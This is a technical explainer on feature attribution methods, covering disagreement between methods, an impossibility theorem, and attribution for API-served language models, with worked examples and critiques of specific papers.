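| Contextual influence, reference 0.5 | −0.092 | −0.230 | How far is the output from the middle of the range this input can produce? |

Two of the scores rank x1 first by size, two rank x2 first, and CI ties them. Both Shapley values are negative even though raising either input raises the output, so someone deciding whether to raise x1 could easily misread its Shapley value of −0.175 as advice to lower it.

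### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. It bothered them when methods differed in the top features, their order, or their signs. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods can't be compared.

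The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The first four use only the top k features of each explanation. The last two columns show all six for the running example, with k = 2 and features ranked by the size of their scores.

| Measure | What it calculates | Narrow fit and Shapley | Shapley and influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both lists contain | 1 | 1 |
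| Rank agreement | Share that both lists have in the same position | 1 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists have with the same sign | 0 | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings, over chosen features | 1 | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order | 1 | 0 |

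They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients. They used two tabular datasets, COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, which has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. They also used news articles and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. They ran the sampling methods until the scores settled or with far more samples than usual, so sampling noise probably explains little of what they found.

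For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, perhaps because it has more features to rank. For news text, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

Some of these measures are much stricter than others. Moving the last word of an 11-word list to the top reduces its rank agreement with the original list to zero. Feature agreement on COMPAS is too lenient, because any two top-five lists drawn from seven features share at least three.

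On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Both score the same superpixels by regression on masks. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The results on tabular data suggest that much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. The first pair measures slopes, while the second multiplies a slope by the input's value or by its distance from a baseline. Krishna and colleagues suggest another reason. Complex models are harder to approximate, so each method makes different errors. That may well add to the disagreement, but better approximation wouldn't eliminate it, because exact slopes and exact Shapley values can rank features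 differently even in a linear model.

### How people choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and Gradient×Input only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched intuition. A further 23% were that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data.

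Choosing the explanation that best matches intuition is risky. An analyst who expects prior convictions to matter will discard the one that ranks race first, and so may miss that the model relies on race.

The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses about daily work described either personal rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. Only 14 people answered, and two of them said they would measure fidelity. This is still a poor result for a group that mostly works with these methods.

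Ribeiro Filho, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) compared six tools, including CIU, in *Black Box Model Explanations and the Expectation of Human Interpretation*. Their random forest predicts whether a homicide will occur in a neighbourhood of Belém, Brazil, in the following month. Its 35 inputs are the month and the number of police reports for each of 34 types of crime. Each tool ranked the inputs for the model as a whole, and the CIU ranking used only CI.

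No two rankings had a correlation above 0.4, and the correlation between Eli5 and Lofo was −0.4. Eli5 measures how much performance falls when noise replaces a column, while Lofo retrains the model without that column. The six tools agreed more at the top of the rankings, where five of them put threats first. Rank correlation gives a swap between 30th and 31st place as much weight as one between first and second, so it can overstate the disagreement for someone who reads only the top few.

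Six public security specialists also ranked the ten crimes they thought most related to homicide. CI correlated significantly with two of these rankings, and Ribeiro Filho and colleagues conclude that it is the most suitable method for this model. This evidence is weak, because about two of the 36 comparisons between tools and experts would reach that significance level by chance, and the two experts gave nearly identical rankings (correlation 0.99). Agreement with experts also measures how plausible an explanation is rather than how faithful it is to the model.

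Some disagreement comes from the models themselves. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one nearly determines another. They say that ranking such a pair reduces to a coin flip. In the earlier dataset with two identical columns, for example, the random seed decides which column gets the larger weight. They propose averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble of models. This makes the ranking more stable, but it no longer shows which column a particular model uses.

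### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, studied what a user can infer about a model's behaviour from its scores. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Complete: the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline (the efficiency axiom).
- Linear: in the sense the proof needs, if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

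For a model f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), these two properties leave only one possible score:

φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − average of gᵢ over the baseline

Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent replacement both satisfy this. Integrated Gradients usually uses a single point as its baseline, so the average is the model's output at that point.

The theorem also requires a class of possible models rich enough that a model's output can change sharply in one region without changing elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

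Suppose the user wants to know whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output, and uses some rule to answer this from the scores. Let a be the probability that the rule says "yes" when the answer is yes, and b the probability that it says "no" when the answer is no, each taken for the model on which that probability is lowest. Then a + b ≤ 1 for any such rule. A coin toss achieves a + b = 1 without using the scores.

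The proof works because φᵢ depends on gᵢ only through its value at one point and its average. The function can change in any way that keeps those two numbers the same. In the running example, we can reflect the curve √x1 left to right between 0.05 and 0.15, so that it becomes √(0.2 − x1) there and stays the same everywhere else. This changes neither the value at 0.1, the centre of the reflection, nor the average.

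| | Original model | Reflected model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output at (0.1, 0.2) | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Average output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | −0.175, −0.147 | −0.175, −0.147 |
| Slope for x1 | 0.79 | −0.79 |
| Output at (0.15, 0.2) | 0.214 | 0.132 |

Raising x1 slightly raises the original model's output and lowers the reflection's, but the two models have identical Shapley values. Any rule based only on those values must therefore predict a rise with the same probability p for both. It is right with probability p for the original and 1 − p for the reflection, which add up to 1. The reflected curve jumps at 0.05 and 0.15, but a neural network could replace the jumps with steep lines and make a small correction elsewhere to restore the average.

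The baseline has to extend beyond the neighbourhood so that the model can be corrected outside it. Suppose the question is whether every nearby input gives a higher output than the present one. A model for which the answer is yes has a higher average output near the input than a model for which the answer is no, so its output must be lower somewhere else for the scores to match.

This result describes the worst case and depends on the user knowing little about the model. If the user knows that the model is linear, dividing a Shapley value by the feature's distance from its average gives the exact slope. The same calculation for x1 in the running example gives −0.175/(0.1 − 0.5) = 0.44, which has the right sign for the original model but the wrong sign for the reflection. Few deployed models contain such a neat reversal, but a user who sees only outputs has no guarantee that a model is smooth.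 The output of a random forest, for example, changes in steps, so a small increase in a feature may have no effect or cause a jump.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to finding spurious features and to algorithmic recourse, which means telling someone what to change to get a better decision. These are two of the main reasons people compute attributions.

The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, and it concerns cases where one method gives different models the same scores, rather than disagreement between methods. Some later accounts state it too broadly. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. The preprint, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), leaves SHAP with conditional replacement to future work. In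 the example above, however, the two inputs are independent, so conditional replacement gives the same Shapley values and fails in the same way.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task before querying the model. They argue that once the task is concrete, simple repeated evaluation of the model can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated. In the reflection example, two queries to either model are enough to determine whether raising x1 from 0.1 to 0.15 would raise the output with x2 unchanged.

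Most useful questions take more than two queries. A rejected applicant might ask whether any change they could realistically make within a year would lead to approval. The analyst lists the permitted changes, draws some at random and queries the model with each. If 5% of the permitted changes lead to approval, 90 random draws have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A single success shows that the answer is yes, but 90 failures only suggest that successful changes are rare or don't exist.

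Direct querying becomes harder when the answer depends on a rare combination. If only one permitted change in 10,000 leads to approval, the same 99% chance of finding one takes about 46,000 random draws, so a good search method would be essential. The applicant also has to specify what counts as realistic, which "Why was I rejected?" leaves open. Attribution requires this decision too, but whoever chooses the baseline and replacement rule makes it, usually without the applicant knowing.

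### Whether contextual importance escapes

The theorem doesn't apply to CI because CI isn't complete. In an additive model, the features' separate ranges add up to the range of the whole model, not to this output's distance from the average. CI also directly measures how far changing this feature alone could move the output. If the model is deterministic, a positive CI proves that the feature can change the output, because the analyst has found two inputs that differ only in that feature and give different outputs. A measured CI of zero is weaker evidence, since the search may have missed a narrow peak.

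However, CI also can't distinguish the two models in the reflection example. Both have the same current output and the same lowest and highest outputs as x1 varies from 0 to 1, so x1 has a CI of 0.5, a CU of 0.316 and the same contextual influence in both. A range, like an average, discards the shape of the curve, so different curves with the same extremes give the same CI.

Narrowing the limits helps CIU answer the user's question only if the analyst chooses limits that match it. With x1 limited to between 0.05 and 0.15, CI is 0.08 in both models, which correctly shows that small changes matter but doesn't show in which direction. Limiting x1 to between 0.1 and 0.15 does answer the question, because CU is then 0 for the original model, whose output can only rise, and 1 for the reflection, whose output can only fall.

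A very narrow linear fit also distinguishes the two models, because it estimates the slope. But it would fail on a question about large changes, since many different curves have the same slope at one point.

### Attributions as hypotheses

The best defence of attribution is that nobody has to stop at the scores. The theorem limits what a user can conclude from them alone, and an analyst with query access can always check. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes a similar view, treating explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation. (Its own proposal is to make agreement between explainers part of a model's training objective, which is open only to the developer and could also produce explainers that agree on a wrong answer.)

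In the newsgroup example, LIME's output suggested that the classifier relied on the word "Posting". An analyst could test the claim that deleting "Posting" lowers the probability of "Atheism" by at least 0.05 in most posts that contain it. Testing this on 100 new posts containing the word takes 200 queries, one with the word and one without it for each post. If the probability falls that far in 90 of them, the analyst has good evidence for the claim, whatever kernel width LIME used. The posts need to be new because the posts used to form the claim will tend to support it.

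Attribution can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to test combinations of features. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and testing all of them over many applications would take a lot of queries. If a Shapley estimate narrows the 20 features to five, only ten pairs and ten groups of three remain.

But an attribution can also leave out the hypothesis that matters. A null explanation, in which every Shapley value is zero, gives the analyst nothing to test. A feature with a low score may also have a large effect at nearby inputs, as the proof shows. An analyst who tests only the top features will miss such effects, so it makes sense to use some queries to test low-ranked features chosen at random. If an audit has a specific concern, such as whether postcode affects loan decisions, the analyst should test postcode directly.

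### Effects on the model and effects in the world

If changing one field of a query changes the model's output, that field has a causal effect, but only on the output. Sarpong and Commey warn that confusing attributions with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses, and that interpreting attributions causally requires assumptions about how the data arose.

The homicide model makes it easy to separate three effects:

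- Typing a smaller number of threats into the model changes its prediction. Queries measure this effect.
- Fewer real threats would also change other inputs, such as the number of assaults, and so change the prediction by a different amount. Predicting this requires knowing how the crimes affect one another.
- Fewer real threats might or might not prevent killings. The model's outputs can't show this, however many queries an analyst sends.

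If the police stopped recording threats, the prediction would change, but the number of killings might not. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues blur this distinction when they suggest that crimes ranked highly only by the tools could help criminologists understand how crime occurs in the city. Criminologists could use the rankings to choose research topics, but they would need evidence from outside the model to explain how crime occurs.

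A model can even depend on a feature that has no connection with the outcome. Suppose people in some neighbourhoods report every kind of offence more readily than people in others. The number of noise complaints would then indicate how readily people report, and the model could use it to adjust the number of reported threats. Noise complaints would get a substantial score, and a careful query test would confirm that the model uses them, even though reducing noise would not prevent any homicides.

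The same gap affects recourse. Suppose queries show that closing a credit card would get an applicant approved. This advice is useful for the current model, provided closing the card doesn't change other fields, such as the applicant's credit score. But if many applicants follow the advice without becoming safer borrowers, the lender may find that the number of cards no longer predicts repayment and retrain the model without it.

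## Attribution for language models reached through an API

The bank's model in the earlier examples takes a fixed list of values and returns a probability. A large language model behind an API takes a prompt of any length and returns text, which usually varies between calls even when the prompt stays the same. Masking, Shapley values and surrogate models all need a number from every query, so the analyst has to calculate one from the text. The analyst also has to separate the effect of changing the prompt, which is sometimes thousands of words long, from the ordinary variation between answers.

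Most of the variation comes from sampling. The model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it draws unlikely ones. A temperature of zero removes most of this randomness, but a hosted model's answers can still vary because the probabilities fluctuate, as Chauvin and colleagues found with GPT-4.1. If customers use the model at a higher temperature, an explanation computed at zero doesn't account for many of the answers they would get.

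### Turning text into a number

The most direct score is the probability of the original answer, which AttriBoT compares with and without each document in the prompt. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score single tokens in a similar way:

score of token i = log [ P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | prompt with token i unknown) ]

They compute the denominator by averaging over every token that could stand in position i, weighting each by its probability given the rest of the prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an exact average has 100,000 terms for each position. They note that these probabilities are easy to get when the model runs locally, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's API.

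An API that returns log probabilities usually does so only for tokens the model has just generated, but the analyst needs them for the old answer under the new prompt. Estimating them by repeated sampling is impractical for long answers. If each of an answer's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000, so the analyst would need tens of thousands of calls to see it once. One-word answers such as "yes" avoid this problem, because a few hundred samples give a good estimate.

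If the API returns only text, the analyst can measure how similar the new answers are to the original one. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another. For tasks with a right answer, the analyst can score each answer as right or wrong. The analyst can also ask a second language model to grade the answers. This works for almost any task, but the second model's grades also vary and reflect its own biases, so the attribution describes both models together.

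These scores can rank the parts of the same prompt differently. Suppose a prompt describes a patient with a headache, mentions that she takes warfarin (a blood thinner that is dangerous to combine with aspirin), and ends with "Answer in French." The model advises against aspirin. The table shows how removing one sentence would probably affect each score.

| Sentence removed | Probability of the original answer | Similarity of multilingual embeddings | Share of answers that advise against aspirin |
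| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Answer in French." | Falls almost to zero | Falls slightly | Stays the same |
| "She takes warfarin." | Falls a lot | Falls slightly | Falls a lot |

The instruction about French is the most important sentence for explaining why the model produced this exact text, but it is irrelevant to why the model advised against aspirin. Embedding similarity could miss the effect of the warfarin sentence because "take aspirin" and "don't take aspirin" are about the same subject and share most of their words.

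Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of facts about a person and asked it to write a biography from those facts alone. Each method then selected the facts that it scored as influential for one sentence of the biography. The researchers measured how well Llama preserved that sentence when given only the selected facts, then subtracted the result when given only the other facts, so a larger difference is better.

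| How the facts were selected | Gap by entailment | Gap by embedding similarity | Gap by log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME, using only text outputs | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching the wording of facts and sentence | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Asking Llama which facts mattered | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

A text comparison that never queries the model scores best on log-likelihood. Llama tends to repeat the wording of its facts, so keeping the facts that share words with its output makes the same wording likely again. The same method does slightly worse than Llama's own account on entailment, which ignores wording. The entailment score drops the "neutral" option and forces a choice between "implies" and "contradicts", so a new biography that doesn't mention the fact still gets a number, which may mean very little.

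### Three methods from 2024

Three methods published in 2024 adapted random masking to language models. They differ mainly in what they need from the API.

| Method | What gets a score | Number calculated from each query | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TokenSHAP | Tokens or words of the prompt | Similarity between the new answer and the original one | Text |
| MExGen | Sentences first, then phrases or words | Log probability of the original answer, or a text similarity | Text is enough |
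| ContextCite | Sentences of the documents supplied with a question | Probability of the original answer, or of one statement in it | Probabilities for a text the analyst supplies |

TokenSHAP, by Goldshmidt and Horovicz, samples subsets of the prompt's tokens, gets an answer to each shortened prompt, and estimates each token's Shapley value from how similar those answers are to the original. It works with any model that returns text. But it measures which tokens keep the answer similar, so it also has the aspirin problem.

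MExGen, developed mainly at IBM, handles long prompts by working from coarse to fine. In a 50-sentence document, the analyst first scores the sentences, then splits only the top few into phrases and scores those. This takes far fewer queries than scoring every word, but it will miss an important word in a low-scoring sentence.

ContextCite, from researchers at MIT, removes random sets of sentences from the documents supplied to the model and measures the probability of the original answer each time. Like LIME, it then fits a sparse weighted sum that predicts this probability from which sentences were kept. These probabilities are much less noisy than sampled text, so a few dozen random removals can be enough. ContextCite cannot be used on most closed models because they do not provide the probability of a given answer.

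Random masks also average out noisy answers efficiently. Suppose a prompt has 100 sentences, the analyst can make 1,000 calls, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the analyst removes one sentence at a time, each sentence gets ten calls, and each average has a standard error of 0.095. With 1,000 random masks that each keep half the sentences, every sentence is present in about 500 calls and absent from about 500, so the difference between the average scores with and without it has a standard error of 0.019. The analyst doesn't need to repeat any mask, because a new mask averages out the noise just as well. However, the result describes how the model behaves with half its prompt missing, which may not be what the user asked about.

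### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

An analyst who wants to keep the rest of the prompt intact has to compare repeated answers to two nearly identical prompts. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, do this with a method called Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA). To score one word, the analyst follows these steps:

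1. Replace the word with a close neighbour in meaning. For "defendant", the replacements include "accused", "respondent" and "litigant".
2. Collect a set of answers to the original prompt and another to the altered prompt, for example 20 of each.
3. Convert every answer to an embedding.
4. Calculate the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, for every pair of answers between the sets and within each set.
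5. Combine the average distances into one number, the energy distance.
6. Shuffle the 40 answers into two new sets of 20 and recalculate the energy distance. Repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.
7. Repeat for the other neighbours and the other places where the word occurs, then average the distances and the p-values.

If X is the set of original answers and Y is the set of new ones, the energy distance is

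E = 2 · d(X, Y) − d(X, X) − d(Y, Y)

where d is the average distance over the pairs. For example, if answers from different sets are 0.30 apart on average, original answers are 0.20 apart and new answers are 0.22 apart, E = 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18. If the word has no effect, answers from different sets should be about as far apart as answers from the same set, and E should be close to zero. The within-set terms are what protect the analyst from mistaking ordinary variation for an effect.

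The code in the appendix is a better guide to implementing DBSA than the formulas in the main text. The text and the formal algorithm put similarities into the formula where distances belong. With similarities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.78, the example gives 1.40 − 1.58 = −0.18, so the word that changes the answers most gets the lowest score and would have a p-value close to 1. The code uses distances and gives the correct sign.

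The within-set averages also include each answer paired with itself. In a set of 20 answers, 20 of the 400 pairs are these self-pairs, which have a distance of zero. Suppose a word has no effect and different answers are 0.2 apart on average, both within and between sets. The self-pairs lower the within-set averages to 0.19, so E is 0.02 instead of zero. This doesn't affect the p-value, since the shuffled sets contain self-pairs too. But the excess halves when the number of samples doubles, so effect sizes from runs with different sample sizes aren't directly comparable.

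An alternative version in the appendix shuffles the pairwise values instead of the answers. This treats the 400 values in a set as independent even though they come from only 20 answers, so chance differences will look significant too often.

The choice of cosine distance has a less obvious consequence. If every embedding has a length of 1, the formula simplifies to

E = (distance between the average embedding of X and the average embedding of Y)²

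With cosine distance, the energy distance E compares only the average embeddings of the two sets of answers, so it is zero whenever those averages match, even if the answers are quite different. Rauba and colleagues chose the energy distance partly to capture more than one aspect of the distribution, which it would do with the ordinary straight-line distance between embeddings. In their tests, the two distances ranked words similarly, so the difference may seldom matter in practice.

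### What a synonym swap measures

DBSA measures sensitivity to small changes in wording, which makes it closer to a slope than to a Shapley value. If a patient's note mentions "chest pain", replacing "pain" with "ache" will probably leave the model's advice unchanged, so "pain" will get a low score even if deleting it would change the diagnosis.

The size of the change in input also varies from word to word. Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as the change in output divided by the size of the change in input, but their algorithm leaves out the division. In their prompt about insider trading, the neighbours of "insider" are "internal", "in-house" and "privileged". "Internal trading" isn't a crime, so "insider" could score high because it has no good synonym. They describe the neighbours as the nearest words in an embedding space, but in the experiments they asked GPT-4 for synonyms, which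 they found worked better than an older word-embedding tool.

The evidence for DBSA consists of illustrative examples and tests of its settings. In a software contract, the highest-scoring words included "agreement" and "California", while "product" and "governed" scored low. Rauba and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model focuses on the critical terms, but this judgement rests on how plausible the scores look. They didn't run benchmark comparisons because, they argue, the task is new and has no correct answers to compare with. They could have created a known answer, for example by instructing the model to change its advice whenever a certain word appears, and then checked whether that word got the top score.

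They also compared word rankings across seven language models. The highest rank correlation between any two models was 0.44, and the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was 0.14. They concluded that DBSA can detect differences between models. But noisy scores would also give low correlations, and the comparison doesn't include two separate runs on the same model, which would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

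### Calls and false alarms

For a prompt of 100 different words, with five neighbours per word and 20 answers per altered prompt, DBSA needs 100 × 5 × 20 = 10,000 calls, plus 20 for the original prompt. Other settings can greatly increase the number of calls.

| Plan for the same 100-word prompt | Calls |
| --- | --- |
| DBSA with 20 samples, using one set of original answers throughout | 10,020 |
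| DBSA with 20 samples, drawing new original answers for every swap | 20,000 |
| DBSA with 40 samples, drawing new original answers for every swap | 40,000 |
| Removing each of six sentences instead, with 20 samples | 140 |

The formal algorithm draws new answers to the original prompt for every swap, and the code uses 40 samples by default. Reusing one set of these answers saves half the calls, but if that set is unusual, it distorts every word's score. Some APIs return several answers per call, which reduces the number of calls but not the amount of generated text the analyst pays for.

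Scoring each word soon becomes impractical as prompts get longer. A 10,000-word prompt needs 100 times as many calls as a 100-word prompt, and each call sends 100 times as much text, so the input costs 10,000 times as much. Scoring sentences or paragraphs is usually the only affordable option. ProxySPEX and similar estimators can reduce the number of masks further if the output depends on only a few interactions.

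Testing many words also produces false alarms. If the analyst runs one test per word at the 5% level, about 5 of 100 irrelevant words will look significant. With five neighbours tested separately, about 25 of 500 swaps will. The analyst can use fresh answers to retest the words that look significant. For five words, this takes about 500 more calls if the original answers are reused, or 1,000 if they are replaced with new ones. If each word gets a single test, only about 0.25 of the five false alarms should survive on average. The analyst could instead lower the threshold to 0.05/100 = 0.0005, but measuring a p-value that small takes at least 2,000 shuffles instead of 500. The extra shuffles require more computation but no more calls.

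DBSA averages the p-values of a word's neighbours. For an irrelevant word, each p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If five such p-values are independent, the chance that their average is below 0.05 is less than 1 in 100,000. Averaging therefore removes nearly all false alarms, but it also hides real effects. If two of the five swaps change the answer completely and the other three do nothing, the p-values might be 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with an average of 0.3.

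This weakens one of the paper's conclusions. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a p-value below 0.05, and Rauba and colleagues say this confirms that the model is stable. But the averaged p-value could easily be above 0.05 even for a word with a strong effect, and a correct p-value above 0.05 may only mean that there were too few samples. Suppose a model gives the right advice 70% of the time, and removing a sentence lowers this to 60%. Detecting that difference in four out of five attempts takes about 350 answers to each prompt.

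### Regression on prompt components

Developers often want to know which parts of a reusable prompt, such as its instructions and examples, help. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) test every combination of the parts and fit a weighted sum like LIME's to the results.

They tested two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, on the question "3+2=". Each prompt contained the question, preceded by one of seven instructions or none, and by any subset of ten worked examples, five of which were right and five wrong. This gave 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. They scored each prompt by dividing the probability that the next token was "5" by the same probability when the prompt contained only the question.

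| Component | Coefficient for Mistral-7B | Coefficient for GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | 0.045 | −3.057 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | 0.069 | −2.929 |
| "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." | 0.134 | 0.069 |
| "2+3=5" | 0.228 | 0.127 |
| "1+3=2" | −0.450 | −0.745 |
| "2+2=3" | −0.586 | −0.144 |

Every wrong example lowered the score for both models. The instructions had erratic effects. For example, both models scored slightly higher when told to subtract when adding. Lauziere and colleagues also fitted interactions between examples. Most of the selected pairs of wrong examples had positive interactions, meaning that the two together lowered the score by less than the sum of their separate effects.

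The coefficient of −3.057 for "Pretend you're a math expert" could mean that the instruction led GPT-OSS-20B to get the sum wrong. But the score depends only on the first token, so the model may instead have started with a word and given the number later. Checking the complete answer would distinguish the two cases.

The fit looks good overall, with adjusted R² values of 0.72 and 0.76, but it fails for the simplest prompt, which contains only the question. The true score there is exactly 1, because the probability is divided by itself, but the regression predicts 1.604 for Mistral and 3.324 for GPT-OSS-20B. For GPT-OSS-20B, this implies a probability of 0.73, when the measured probability was 0.22. The coefficients therefore describe average effects across prompts full of examples, and they don't reliably predict the effect of adding one component to a bare question.

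Lauziere and colleagues propose, but haven't demonstrated, using the method on closed models by recording whether each answer is correct and fitting a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes/no outcome. Drawing 20 answers to each of the 8,192 prompts would take 163,840 calls, but one answer to each of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would probably be enough for a first look. Each example would appear in about half of those 1,000 prompts, and the estimate of its effect on the share of correct answers would have a standard error of about 0.03.

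### A trained surrogate that needs no calls

A company that has to explain thousands of answers could train a model to produce the attributions. Rezaee and colleagues present such a method, ESCI, which makes all its API calls in advance. It scores each sentence of the prompt by its influence on one chosen sentence of the answer.

The analyst first collects prompts and the target model's answers to them, about 20,000 calls in all, and converts every sentence to an embedding. A surrogate then learns to give each prompt and answer a number called an energy, which is low when the two belong together. Training shows it a real pair alongside mismatched ones and minimises

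loss = −log [ exp(−E(real pair)/τ) / ( exp(−E(real pair)/τ) + Σ exp(−E(mismatched pair)/τ) ) ]

where τ is a constant. The loss is small when the real pair has a much lower energy than the others. Some mismatched pairs contain answers written by people or other models, which teach the surrogate the target model's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of an answer to a different prompt, which teach it to connect particular sentences.

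A second network, the interpreter, then learns to give each prompt sentence a mask value between 0 and 1. It minimises

energy(selected sentences, target sentence) − energy(remaining sentences, target sentence) + penalty for selecting many sentences

The interpreter learns to select a few sentences that fit the target sentence well and leave out those that fit it badly. After training, it explains a new answer in one step without calling the language model. The two networks have about 181 million parameters in total, compared with 8 billion for the Llama model in the tests.

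Rezaee and colleagues tested ESCI on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o mini. They used the biographies and HC3, a dataset of questions on everyday topics, medicine and law. The surrogate distinguished the true source of a sentence from a distractor on the same topic in 95.4% of cases. With GPT-4o mini on HC3, ESCI's top-ranked sentence was among the top choices of other language models 64% to 75% of the time, which shows that its choices are plausible. The main tests of faithfulness used the biographies and the two open models.

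| Method | Llama: entailment / similarity / log-likelihood | Gemma: entailment / similarity / log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESCI | 0.108 / 0.023 / 0.124 | 0.228 / 0.023 / 0.204 |
| LIME, using only text outputs | 0.131 / 0.301 / 0.421 | 0.250 / 0.298 / 0.421 |
| The model's own account | 0.066 / −0.099 / −0.147 | 0.289 / −0.065 / 0.014 |

LIME had a larger gap than ESCI on all three scores for both models. The difference was small by entailment, so ESCI may be a reasonable trade for a company that can't afford repeated calls. Rezaee and colleagues say ESCI does better than asking the target model to explain itself, but Gemma's own explanation did best of all by entailment, their preferred score.

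The ESCI paper calculates that ESCI needs fewer total calls than LIME after 20 prompts, because LIME used 1,000 calls for each. That comparison favors ESCI, because 1,000 calls is a lot for prompts of about 15 sentences. Removing one sentence at a time (leave-one-out), with 20 answers to each version, takes 320 calls, and ESCI would then need 63 prompts to break even. With log probabilities, leave-one-out needs only 16 calls, which raises the break-even point to 1,250 prompts. This version reached an entailment gap of 0.123 on Llama, slightly above ESCI's 0.108.

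A more basic objection is that ESCI explains how the surrogate matches sentences. In its standard form, it never sends the language model an altered prompt, so it provides no direct evidence of how removing a sentence would change the answer. Suppose a prompt states where a famous scientist was born, and the answer repeats it. The two sentences match whether the birthplace came from the prompt or from the model's training. Rezaee and colleagues accept that their attribution is observational, not causal. They include an optional step that queries the language model with masked prompts during the surrogate's training, which would supply some of the missing evidence, but they found it unnecessary on standard benchmarks.

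An analyst could still use ESCI, as one example shows. A user asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and adds "Explain like I'm five." The answer begins with a box of cookies. For one sentence of the answer, ESCI attributes 0.82 of the influence to the instruction and 0.18 to the question, while Gemini attributes 0.20 to the instruction and 0.80 to the question. The analyst could test whether the cookies depend on the instruction by calling the model forty times, half of them without the instruction.

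### An audit of models that return probabilities

Some newer models avoid the problem of scoring text because they return probabilities instead of prose. Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audits five open-weight models of this type with KernelSHAP, LIME and leave-one-out, and tests their accuracy and calibration.

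These models make attribution much faster. KernelSHAP took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds per input using 512 altered copies, whereas Delaunay considers generating 500 or more answers per explanation prohibitively expensive for ordinary language models.

The audit also found that the "confidence" these models report is not an estimate of how often they are right. For the models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, it is a fixed formula:

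confidence = 1 − H/ln K

where K is the number of options and H = −Σ p · ln p is the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over them. For one emergency patient, a model gave "immediate" a probability of 0.896, "urgent" 0.061 and "non-urgent" 0.043. The formula gives 0.632, exactly the confidence it reported. A nurse could easily read this as a 63% chance that the decision is correct, but it only restates the three probabilities.

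Asking several questions in one request can change the answers. With the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, adding a second question flipped 11.7% to 22.4% of yes/no answers. With the 4-billion-parameter version, it flipped at most 0.2%. An analyst who combines questions to save calls should first check that the answers stay the same.

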